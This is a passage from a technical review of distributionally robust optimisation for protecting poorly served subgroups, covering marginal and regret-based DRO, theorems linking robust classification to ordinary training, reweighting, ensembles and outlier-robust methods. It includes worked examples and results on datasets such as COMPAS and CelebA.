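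Marginal DRO did better in simulations than the slow rate suggests. In a version of the example with 1 to 10 inputs, it was substantially better than the alternatives with as few as 500 examples. With 50 inputs, it did worse than joint DRO at 100 examples but beat both joint DRO and ERM with more than 1,000. Loss on the worst-off inputs stayed within 1.2 times that of an ideal model fitted with knowledge of the two groups, even though training used $\alpha = 0.3$ and the minority's share was 0.15. The results held when the smoothness setting was varied over several orders of magnitude.

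Computation is a harder limit, because there is one transfer variable for every pair of examples, so 10,000 examples need 100 million variables. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) states that the training method often takes too much computation to be practical and does not scale to deep networks, which can overfit their training data.

They therefore estimate the marginal worst case only for a finished model. Their method fits a second model on one part of the data to predict the first model's loss from chosen attributes, such as age and race. It then ranks the people in the other part by predicted loss. The estimate is approximately the average observed loss among the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest predictions. A person's own outcome does not affect their rank, so bad luck cannot put anyone in the worst-off fraction. The method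 also gives confidence intervals, and the estimate's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if the error in the predicted losses shrinks only at about $n^{-1/3}$. The developer must name and record the attributes, but does not have to define groups from them.

Li and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. They suggest basing $\alpha$ on the smallest group that a developer definitely wants to protect. For example, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data. A developer can also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest group share at which the model stays within it.

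### Unrecorded differences between groups

Marginal DRO can miss a badly served group if its members have the same recorded features as everyone else. Suppose borrowers with identical files default at different rates because some have irregular incomes that the lender does not record. The conditional risk averages over both kinds of borrower, and no reweighting of files can separate them.

Duchi and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on how much an unrecorded factor $C$ can matter:

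$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X, C]\,\big| \le \delta$$

If the limit holds, any large enough group defined by both the inputs and the hidden factor has a risk of at most the marginal bound plus $\delta$. In the lending example, suppose the model is wrong for 20% of people with any given file but for 35% of those with irregular incomes. Then $\delta$ must be at least 0.15, and the bound rises from 0.20 to at least 0.35.

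The training method adds a fixed penalty, proportional to $\delta$, to every transfer of loss. The penalty applies even between people with identical inputs, because the difference between their losses might reflect the hidden factor $C$. With $\delta = 0$ the method is ordinary marginal DRO, and as $\delta$ goes to infinity it becomes joint DRO. In a simulation, models trained with a larger $\delta$ generally did better as the hidden factor's actual influence grew, while joint DRO and ERM did worse than the adjusted models. The developer can't estimate the right $\delta$ from the data, because nobody has recorded $C$, and so has to choose it on other grounds.

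Joint DRO's conservatism is therefore useful because it protects a group that differs from otherwise similar people in ways nobody measured. However, the method cannot distinguish that group from people whose losses are high only by chance.

### Word ratings, wines and reoffending

In the most favourable test with real data, models predicted how similar two words are. Thirteen people had rated each pair on a scale from 0 to 10. Duchi and colleagues trained on 1,989 individual ratings and tested against the average rating for each pair, which removes much of the noise. All the methods had a low average error, but on the hardest 5% or so of word pairs, ERM's predictions were close to random. Joint DRO cut the error there by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. The repeated ratings, which most applications lack, also helped to tune the smoothness setting.

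In a second test, models learned to predict quality scores from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines and then scored white wines. Marginal DRO had lower losses than ERM and joint DRO at every size of worst-off group, including the whole set of white wines. White wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, so the theory does not cover this result. It may be due to a general stabilising effect on the predictions rather than protection of hidden groups.

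The third test is closest to the usual concerns about fairness. Duchi and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of people convicted of crimes, where the outcome is whether they reoffended after release. For each of seven attributes, such as being female, they split the test data into people with and without the attribute and measured the classification error in the group that did worse. The methods used these attributes as inputs but not as group labels. The table gives averages over 100 random splits into training and test data, with ERM's error in per cent and the differences in percentage points. The two joint versions differ in the power applied to the excess loss, and the two marginal versions in their smoothness setting.

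| Attribute | ERM error | Joint DRO (squared excess) | Joint DRO (CVaR) | Marginal DRO (0.01) | Marginal DRO (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
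| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO raised the error on all seven splits, by 1 to 11 points. Marginal DRO lowered it on six of them, by up to 2.6 points. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 3%, for young against old, but its table shows a slight loss for the young and the largest gain for the "other race" split.

The difference matters because the young split had by far the highest error to begin with. The worst-group error over all seven splits was 44.6% under ERM, and marginal DRO did not reduce it. Reoffending is also one of the cases where Duchi and colleagues expect unrecorded factors, such as income and location, to differ between groups. The experiment is good evidence that joint DRO can do harm when outcomes are noisy, but weaker evidence that marginal DRO helps the people who are worst served.

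### Subtracting the loss that no model could avoid

Averaging over outcomes removes the effect of luck, but a group whose outcomes are inherently harder to predict will still have a high expected loss, even with the best model. Worst-case training may then concentrate on that group with no benefit. In the earlier regression example, where the correct slopes were 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority, this happened when the majority's outcomes were noisy enough to keep the minimax slope at 1.

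Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing each group's risk with the best that any available model could achieve for it. The difference is the group's regret, and training minimises the highest one:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \left\{ R_k(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_k(\theta') \right\}$$

In the regression example, with an input variance of 1, the regrets are $(\theta - 1)^2$ and $(\theta - 3)^2$. Neither depends on the noise in either group, so the solution is always a slope of 2.

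Agarwal and Zhang give a simpler case. In a predictable group every value is 0.1, and in a noisy group the values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A developer must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both groups, with squared loss. Choosing 0.3 gives a risk of 0.04 for the predictable group and 0.29 for the noisy one, while choosing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst risk selects 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's risk by 0.03 but raises the predictable group's by 0.21. Minimising the worst regret instead selects 0.3.

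*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for squared loss, regret equals the squared distance between the model's predictions and the true average outcome for each input, minus the smallest such distance that the model class allows. The method minimises regret through a game in which an opponent looks for a function of the inputs that predicts the model's errors. The opponent can't exploit pure noise, because no function of the inputs predicts it. The selection rules in marginal DRO work on the same principle.

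### What regret requires and what it forgives

These methods normally need group labels, because the developer must estimate the lowest achievable risk separately for each group. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm fits a separate model to each group, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, train the separate models and the shared model at the same time. Their estimates of each group's lowest achievable risk are inaccurate at first and bias the early steps, but they improve fast enough for the method to converge at a nearly optimal rate. When the predictor is a neural network, Hastings and colleagues avoid much of the computation needed to fit one model per group, and they report comparable performance on a standard set of face photographs.

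*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats many labelled groups as a sample from a larger collection, and proves a guarantee that extends to unseen groups if the labelled ones approximate them well. The paper applies the method to kidney transplants, with hundreds of transplant centres as the groups. The method would still miss a group spread thinly across all the centres.

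Agarwal and Zhang also give a formula that needs no labels. For all reweightings with density ratios up to $1/\alpha$, the worst regret is

$$\sup_{\theta'} \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \ell(\theta'; Z) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

This is the CVaR of the amount by which the model does worse than a rival, maximised over rivals, so computing it means searching over all rival models. The formula also brings back the problem of luck, because it reweights individual outcomes. If a model calls tails for every toss of a fair coin, a rival that always calls heads is right on every toss that lands heads, and the model is wrong on all of them. Those tosses are half the data, so the worst regret at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 1, although neither model can predict the coin. Reweighting only the inputs would avoid this, but Agarwal and Zhang point out that the formula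 would then not apply.

The choice between risk and regret can matter even without hidden groups. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies shifts that move data points a limited distance. When a model predicts many outcomes at once, ordinary DRO's regret can exceed the best achievable level by a factor that grows with the number of variables. Minimising the worst regret instead reaches that level up to a constant. With a single outcome, both methods achieve the best rate.

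A model with low regret can still have a high loss for some group. Agarwal and Zhang describe a choice between one model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 for two groups and another with losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third model has a loss of 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Minimising the worst regret selects the first model, though almost anyone would prefer the second, because the second model's loss for the first group is slightly further above the lowest that group could have. In the example with a noisy majority on the right, the minimax-regret slope is about −0.48. The left group's loss falls to 0.26, but the right group's rises to 1.06, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the solutions in the earlier table.

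Regret also takes the available data and models as given. Even the best model for borrowers with short credit histories may make many mistakes. This group could then have zero regret but the highest risk of any group, even though a lender might be able to reduce that risk by collecting better information.

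## When worst-case training returns the ordinary classifier

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which counts every mistake as a loss of 1, so the worst-off people are simply those the model got wrong. Suppose that a model has an error rate of $e$. If $e$ is at most $\alpha$, the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the population contains all the mistakes, and its average loss is $e/\alpha$. If $e$ is higher, the fraction contains nothing but mistakes. CVaR, the average loss within that fraction, is therefore

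$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left\{1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right\}$$

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) use this formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* to show that ERM already gives the lowest possible CVaR when the loss is the error rate. CVaR is the same whether the mistakes fall evenly across the population or mostly on one group. The bound is also no tighter than the loose one in the first section, the average risk divided by the group's share.

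### Two classifiers and a minority

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population and a developer sets $\alpha$ to 0.2 to protect it. The table compares two classifiers. Its last column uses the chi-square ball of radius 4, which also covers every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population.

| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | CVaR | Chi-square bound |
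|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 11% | 11% | 11% | 0.55 | 0.74 |

B cuts the minority's error rate from 30% to 11% and raises the average by only one point, but both robust criteria rank A higher. Their bounds are valid. One possible group consists of everyone B gets wrong plus enough other people to make up a fifth of the population. B's error rate on this group is 55%, and the same construction for A gives 50%. Every classifier has such a group, and the error rate on it depends only on the classifier's total number of mistakes.

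A smaller $\alpha$ makes the problem worse. At $\alpha = 0.1$, both classifiers have a CVaR of 1. If even the best available classifier has an error rate of $\alpha$ or more, every classifier has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot rank them.

### Three theorems about classification

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove a more general result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Their theorems cover uncertainty sets that limit the average of some convex function of the density ratio, such as the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler balls.

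The first theorem shows that ranking models by robust error rate gives the same order as ranking them by average error, except that all models with a robust error rate of 1 are tied. This holds for any kind of model, in the population and in a finite sample. For the chi-square ball, a model with average error $e$ has a robust error rate of $e + \sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$ as long as $e$ is at most $1/(1+r)$, and over that range the robust error rate rises with $e$. A developer who tunes a model's settings by its robust error rate will therefore choose the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

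Developers rarely train on the error rate directly, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged. They minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. With labels of +1 and −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where the margin $z$ is the model's score multiplied by the true label. For a correct prediction, the margin is positive and grows with the model's confidence.

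Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers losses such as the logistic loss, under strong assumptions. The developer must know the true distribution of the data, the model must be able to be any function of the inputs, and the function that defines the uncertainty set must be differentiable. The loss must treat the labels symmetrically and be "classification-calibrated", which means that minimising its average with an unrestricted model gives the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier predicts the most probable label for each input, so it has the lowest possible average error. Under these conditions, at least one DRO solution makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier. Any other solution can differ from it only on inputs that have no weight in the worst-case distribution.

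Suppose that 70% of borrowers with a certain file repay, but the model's score for that file predicts default. Reversing the sign of the score swaps the two possible losses, so 30% of these borrowers now have the higher loss instead of 70%. An unrestricted model can do this without changing anyone else's score, so the change cannot raise any of the bounds. Worst-case training may change how confident the model is, but predicting the less common label brings no benefit.

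The third theorem drops the assumptions of unlimited data and an unrestricted model. It applies to any model with a single numerical output, including a neural network, if the loss is differentiable. Any solution at which the gradient of the DRO objective is zero also has a zero gradient under ERM with a steeper loss. The slope of this steeper loss is the slope of the original loss multiplied by the worst-case weight, which depends on an example only through its loss and never falls as that loss rises.

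For the Kullback–Leibler ball, the weights grow exponentially with the loss. At one particular radius, the weight is proportional to $e^{\ell}$, and the steeper version of the logistic loss is the exponential loss, $e^{-z}$, apart from a constant. The exponential loss is 148 times as steep at a margin of −5 as at the decision boundary, whereas the logistic loss is only about twice as steep. Worst-case training therefore gives more influence to badly misclassified examples, whichever group they come from.

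Hu and colleagues also show that if the original loss is a convex, calibrated function of the margin, the steeper loss is normally calibrated too. The exception is when examples on the decision boundary get no weight, so that all the weight falls on misclassified examples. Otherwise, ERM and DRO have the same target, which is the best classifier for the training distribution.

### Why regression and simple models partly escape

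In regression, developers usually train and evaluate a model with the same loss, such as squared error, so a steeper loss changes the result in the intended direction. This is why DRO moved the guess in the earlier toy problem from −0.8 towards 0 and reduced the minority's loss.

The theorems apply only partly to restricted classifiers, because a straight boundary may be unable to match the Bayes classifier everywhere, and different surrogate losses then lead to different compromises. In the example with two classifiers, suppose A has a surrogate loss of 1.5 for each mistake and 0.1 for each correct prediction, and B has losses of 1.0 and 0.2. The average loss is 0.24 for A and 0.29 for B, so ERM selects A. CVaR is 0.80 for A and 0.64 for B, so DRO selects B. The minority benefits, but only because B's mistakes happen to be less confident. If A had made the less confident mistakes, DRO could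 have chosen A. The earlier gains on typewritten digits came from a linear classifier, so they do not contradict the theorems.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets. They measured worst-case error under shifts in the mix of known classes and, on four of the datasets, also under shifts in the mix of subcategories within classes. Ordinary DRO had a higher average error than ERM in all 12 comparisons, and its worst-case error was higher in nine and lower in only two. Hu and colleagues suspect that the steeper loss made DRO too sensitive to outliers. However, the uncertainty set was fairly small. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, it is guaranteed to cover a group only if that group makes up at least 61% of the population, so the experiment provides little evidence about protecting small minorities.

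The mismatch between surrogate losses and error rates also affects methods that move data points instead of reweighting them. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that Wasserstein DRO with a common surrogate loss can rank a classifier with nearly the highest possible robust error rate above one with a robust error rate of zero.

### When a model fits every training example

Flexible neural networks often fit their whole training set, which leaves DRO little to reweight. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) states a result that applies as a network nears this point. If at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the losses are zero and none are negative, CVaR equals the average loss divided by $\alpha$. For example, if a network has no loss on 95% of its training examples, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is five times the average loss, however the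 remaining losses are distributed. CVaR and the average loss therefore fall by the same proportion.

Once all the training losses are zero, every group's training risk is zero and the bound holds trivially. The model may still make many mistakes on new data from a minority group because it was trained on few examples from that group, and these mistakes can't be detected from the training losses.

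Many models can fit the same training set. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under certain conditions, the weights on the examples do not affect which of these models training finds. The results cover any method that gives each example a weight, fixed or changing, and repeatedly takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. These methods include DRO and ERM, which gives every example the same weight.

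The argument is simplest for a linear model, $f(x) = \langle\theta, x\rangle$, with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. With weights $q_i^{(t)}$ and a learning rate $\gamma$, each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \big(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Each step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. The total change from the starting point is therefore a linear combination of the inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such change fits all the examples. So whenever the training error goes to zero, training reaches the same model, whatever the weights were.

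Starting from zero, gradient descent on two examples with inputs $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ and outcomes 1 and −1 ends at $\theta = (0,1,-1)$. Weighting the second example ten times as heavily makes the model fit it sooner but does not change the end point. Adding any nonzero multiple of $(1,-1,-1)$ to $\theta$ gives another solution with the same two predictions, but gradient descent never reaches these solutions because that direction is at right angles to both inputs.

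Zhai and colleagues prove that the training error goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every weight settles at a positive value. CVaR's exact weights may not all settle at positive values, because examples below the threshold get a weight of zero. The result about the end point still applies if CVaR training reaches zero error anyway. In a test with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), models trained with equal weights, weights that balanced the two digits, and adaptive group weights all converged to the same parameters.

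The result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The proof requires a smooth activation function and a particular starting point. Classification needs a different argument, because the logistic loss never reaches zero and the parameters grow without limit. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues show that the direction of the parameters approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weighting examples does not change this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and the copies do not change which boundary is farthest from the data.

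### Regularisation, early stopping and real training runs

A penalty on large parameter changes can make the weights matter only if it prevents the model from fitting the data closely. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network with squared loss still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the six-image test, a penalty of 0.1 left the end point unchanged. With a penalty of 10, the three methods reached different end points, but none fitted the data fully. Sagawa and colleagues had similarly found that group DRO needed strong regularisation when the groups were known.

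The theorems describe training that continues indefinitely, so they also don't apply when training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network to recognise four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights that balanced the classes, it made similar progress on all four digits by step 70. In their simplified model, the weights equalise how fast the network learns different distinctions but don't change where training ends.

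The theorems may also describe an end point that real training does not reach. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied networks that are first trained normally and then have only their last layer retrained. On four standard datasets, convergence to the maximum-margin classifier was extremely slow. Retraining helped the worst group mainly when the new data had a better balance of groups, and gave no improvement over ERM when the balance was unchanged.

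Weights can work well in this kind of retraining, because the last layer has relatively few parameters and often cannot fit all the data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) calculate the weight that equalises two classes' error rates for a linear classifier with squared loss and normally distributed inputs. Let $\pi$ be the minority class's share and $\delta$ the number of input variables divided by the number of examples. The minority's weight should be

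$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

When the minority share is 20%, the usual weight is 4, the ratio of the class sizes. The formula gives 7 if there are five examples per input variable, and no weight can equalise the errors if there are 2.5 or fewer. Smaller datasets also required larger weights in tests on photographs of faces.

*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) likewise finds, on synthetic data, that estimated weights can improve predictions in parts of the input space. But *Contextures* cites a large comparison in which reweighting did no better than ERM on most real datasets. The researchers attributed earlier reports of success to poorly tuned ERM baselines. Zhai and colleagues add that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks but has not brought significant gains in real applications.

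### Adding structure to the allowed shifts

Hu and colleagues trace their negative results partly to the freedom to reweight each example separately. Their remedy is to sort the data into categories and reweight whole categories. For a chi-square ball that is not too large, the robust risk becomes

$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \alpha_k \big(R_k(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)^2}$$

The second term measures how unevenly the risk falls on the categories. If the categories are the majority and minority in the earlier example and $r = 4$, the result is 0.30 for A and 0.11 for B. These equal the worst-group error rates, so the method now selects B.

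In their experiments, this version had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 of 12 comparisons, but sometimes its average error was much higher. On one dataset of letters, the worst-case error fell from 52% to 43% while the average error rose from 18% to 34%. The developer must also specify the categories, so the method protects a hidden group only if those categories roughly separate its members from everyone else.

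Marginal DRO adds structure without specifying groups. But when the input fully determines the correct label, its bound equals the joint DRO bound, so any benefit must come from requiring similar inputs to get similar weights.

A neural network can also learn the weights. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) introduced a version that represents the worst-case distribution with a generative model of the data. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replace the generative model with a network that takes each example and its label and outputs a weight. This network is trained to raise the weighted loss and the classifier to lower it, with a penalty that discourages extreme weights. Because the network has limited flexibility, it should raise weights more easily for a recognisable kind of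 example than for a scattered set of mistakes.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on four datasets. BiasedSST contains film reviews with an added misleading word, and FDCL18 contains tweets labelled for toxicity and sorted by dialect. Waterbirds contains images of birds against land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
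|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 4.7 | 15.7 | 68.5 | 41.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| Learned weights | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

CVaR did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets, and the chi-square ball made little difference. Of the methods that don't use known groups, learned weights gave the best result on every dataset, and they nearly matched DRO with known groups on the tweets. On CelebA they closed less than a third of the gap between ERM and DRO with known groups, and results varied considerably between runs. Average accuracy fell by 5 points on the tweets and 8 on the film reviews. Learned weights work by reweighting, so Zhai and colleagues' argument would apply to them if training continued until the classifier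 fitted all the training data.

### Randomised ensembles

The formula for CVaR at the start of this section assumes that each person's prediction is either right or wrong. If the system picks one of several models at random for each prediction, a person's expected loss can be any number between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models, each 90% accurate, in which no person is misclassified by more than one of them. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Choosing among the five at random keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR to 0.2, because no one's chance of an error exceeds one in five.

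Randomisation can also correct the ranking of A and B. Suppose a developer has five versions of A with the same error rates, and their mistakes overlap as little as possible. Half of the minority are then misclassified by two of the models and the other half by one. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the CVaR of the ensemble is 0.30, which is the minority's error rate. Five versions of B would have a CVaR of 0.20, so the method would select B. The minority benefits from the choice of B but not from randomisation alone, because a group's error rate under a random choice is the average of the models' error rates for that group. A random choice among the five versions of A would still misclassify 30% of the minority on average. If all the models made the same mistakes, randomisation would not lower CVaR either.

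To build an ensemble, Zhai and colleagues use boosting, which trains models one after another and gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. An optimisation step then chooses the probability of using each model to minimise CVaR on validation data. Changing $\alpha$ requires repeating only this step. They tested the method on COMPAS, CelebA and the everyday-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ensemble's CVaR was much lower than ERM's at small $\alpha$ and about the same at large $\alpha$. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as training one.

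In these tests, Zhai and colleagues scored the ensembles by CVaR and did not report the error of any demographic group. They acknowledge that the model with the lowest CVaR does not necessarily have the lowest worst-group risk, and that the improvement came from lower accuracy for the majority. Random selection can also be abused, because someone refused a credit card could keep applying until the system picked a model that approved them.

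More common ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, can widen gaps between groups. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that ensembling helped some groups more than others in facial analysis and medical imaging. This may be because the networks disagreed more about some groups than others. Adjusting the ensemble's decisions afterwards was an effective remedy, but it uses group labels.

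### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their effect on fully fitted classifiers because the usual losses shrink exponentially as the margin grows. If the loss at margin $z$ is $e^{-z}$, an example with ten times the weight needs a margin only 2.3 higher to have the same weighted loss, and that fixed difference becomes negligible as margins grow without limit. If the loss shrinks like $1/z$, the same example needs ten times the margin, so the weight still matters however large the margins become.

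They prove that for a linear classifier with such a loss, the final direction depends on the weights. In a setting with two classes of very unequal size, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8 on balanced test data, while the new loss can bring the error close to zero. The best weight is roughly the cube of the class ratio, so a class outnumbered ten to one needs a weight of about 1,000.

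Wang and colleagues then trained neural networks to 100% accuracy on two imbalanced image datasets. One contained ten times as many cats as dogs. The other was a small sample of CelebA with four groups, the smallest of which had 33 photographs. Reweighting had little effect with the usual loss. When both losses used weights, the new one gave up to 9 points higher test accuracy. Early stopping improved results with both losses and left the new one with a clear advantage only on the cats and dogs.

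Other changes require a larger margin for small classes or shift the model's scores in their favour after training. In *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, Mor and Carmon (2025) find that both adjustments work when well tuned, though neither was better in every case. They also confirm that reweighting has little effect once a model fits its training data. In their analytical model, ordinary training fails because noise from the many majority examples outweighs what the classifier learns about the minority class.

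All these methods take their weights or margins from known classes or groups. A developer without group labels would have to derive the weights from the losses, and the third theorem of Hu and colleagues would then apply to the new loss too. Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more training examples or starting from a model already trained on a large dataset, neither of which needs weights. In their analysis, the end point of training depends only on the training data and the starting parameters, so both options can change it.

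## When the worst-off data are errors or outliers

A good model usually has a high loss on a mislabelled photograph or a mistyped number, so worst-case training gives such mistakes extra weight. Classical robust statistics instead removes data points that fit badly or limits their influence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains the difference by timing. DRO assumes the worst because the change it guards against will come after training. In robust statistics the data are already corrupted, so the statistician can look for traces of the corruption and try to undo it. According to *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), Jiang and Xie proposed in 2021 to replace DRO's worst case with a best case, which they argue reproduces several classical robust estimators.

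A few data errors can give worst-case training a higher worst-group risk than ordinary training. In the toy problem where 90% of people have the value −1 and 10% have +1, minimising CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a guess of 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose that someone has typed 19 instead of −1 for 1% of people, all from the majority. The guess then rises to 1, and the majority's loss, measured against its true values, is 4. ERM's guess moves only from −0.8 to −0.6, and its worst-group loss is the minority's, at 2.56.

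### The same data with two explanations

No algorithm can always tell an error from a badly served person. Zhai and colleagues prove this in *DORO* with a choice between two models. A specialised model has a loss of 0 on 99% of the training data and 10 on the other 1%, while a uniform model has a loss of 0.5 on everything. If the 1% are real people, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1.0 for the specialised model and 0.5 for the uniform one, so the uniform model is better. If they are errors, the true values are 0 and 0.5, and the specialised model is better. Because the training data are identical in the two cases, any fixed rule picks the same model in both, and in one of them that model's CVaR is 0.5 higher than the other model's.

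The error that corrupt data cause depends on how large the losses can be. If the fourth moment of the loss (the average of its fourth power) is bounded and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data is corrupt, the unavoidable error grows as $\epsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and as $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for the chi-square ball. Halving this error therefore requires reducing the corrupt fraction by a factor of about 2.5 for CVaR and 16 for the chi-square ball. The chi-square ball is more sensitive to extreme losses because its objective squares each loss's excess over a threshold.

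### Removing a fifth of the COMPAS data

Zhai and colleagues looked for this problem in COMPAS, the reoffending data from the section on noisy outcomes. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases and measured its accuracy for four overlapping groups: white people, everyone else, men and women. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The DRO objectives fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimiser was working.

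The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training cases with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 cases, DRO became stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got slightly worse, but both DRO methods got much worse and became unstable again.

The flipped labels are good evidence that errors harm DRO, because the researchers knew those labels were wrong. The removed cases are harder to interpret. ERM misclassified about 31% of people in the test data. If its error rate in training was similar, the number of cases removed, 1,000, was nearly two-thirds of the number it misclassified. Many of the removed records were probably accurate but described people whose behaviour was hard to predict from their files. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine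 cases and keep outliers, and they do not report the race or sex of the people removed.

### How DORO trims and reweights

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), ignores the very highest losses and applies worst-case training to the rest. The developer chooses $\epsilon$, the fraction to ignore, as well as $\alpha$. With a batch of 400 images, $\epsilon = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, each training step works as follows:

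1. Compute the loss of all 400 images and sort them.
2. Drop the two with the highest losses.
3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that minimises the dual formula for the other 398. For CVaR, this puts all the weight on the worst-off fifth of them, about 80 images.
4. Take a gradient step on those images.

The chi-square version differs only in the formula at the third step. DORO doesn't discard images permanently, so an image it drops at one step can count again later, when the model has changed.

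For CVaR, the objective behind these steps is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}(\theta) = \min_{P'} \Big\{ \text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta; P') \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)\,P' + \epsilon\,\tilde{P} \Big\}$$

Here $P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of the training data, including errors. Removing a fraction $\epsilon$ of it, denoted $\tilde{P}$, leaves $P'$. The minimum is the best case over what to remove, and CVaR is the worst case over how to reweight what remains.

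Zhai and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser of this objective achieves the best possible rates given above. They also bound the worst-group risk in the clean population. If $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss there, and $\epsilon$ is at least the true fraction of errors, then

$$R_{\max}(\theta) \le \max\left\{ 3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}(\theta),\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}} \right\}$$

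More data cannot reduce the second term, which is $3.0\sigma$ when $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any group with a share of at least $\alpha$ has a risk of at most $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ under any model, which is $3.2\sigma$ here. The theorem can improve on this bound only when $\epsilon$ is below about a ninth of $\alpha$.

### Results on faces and online comments

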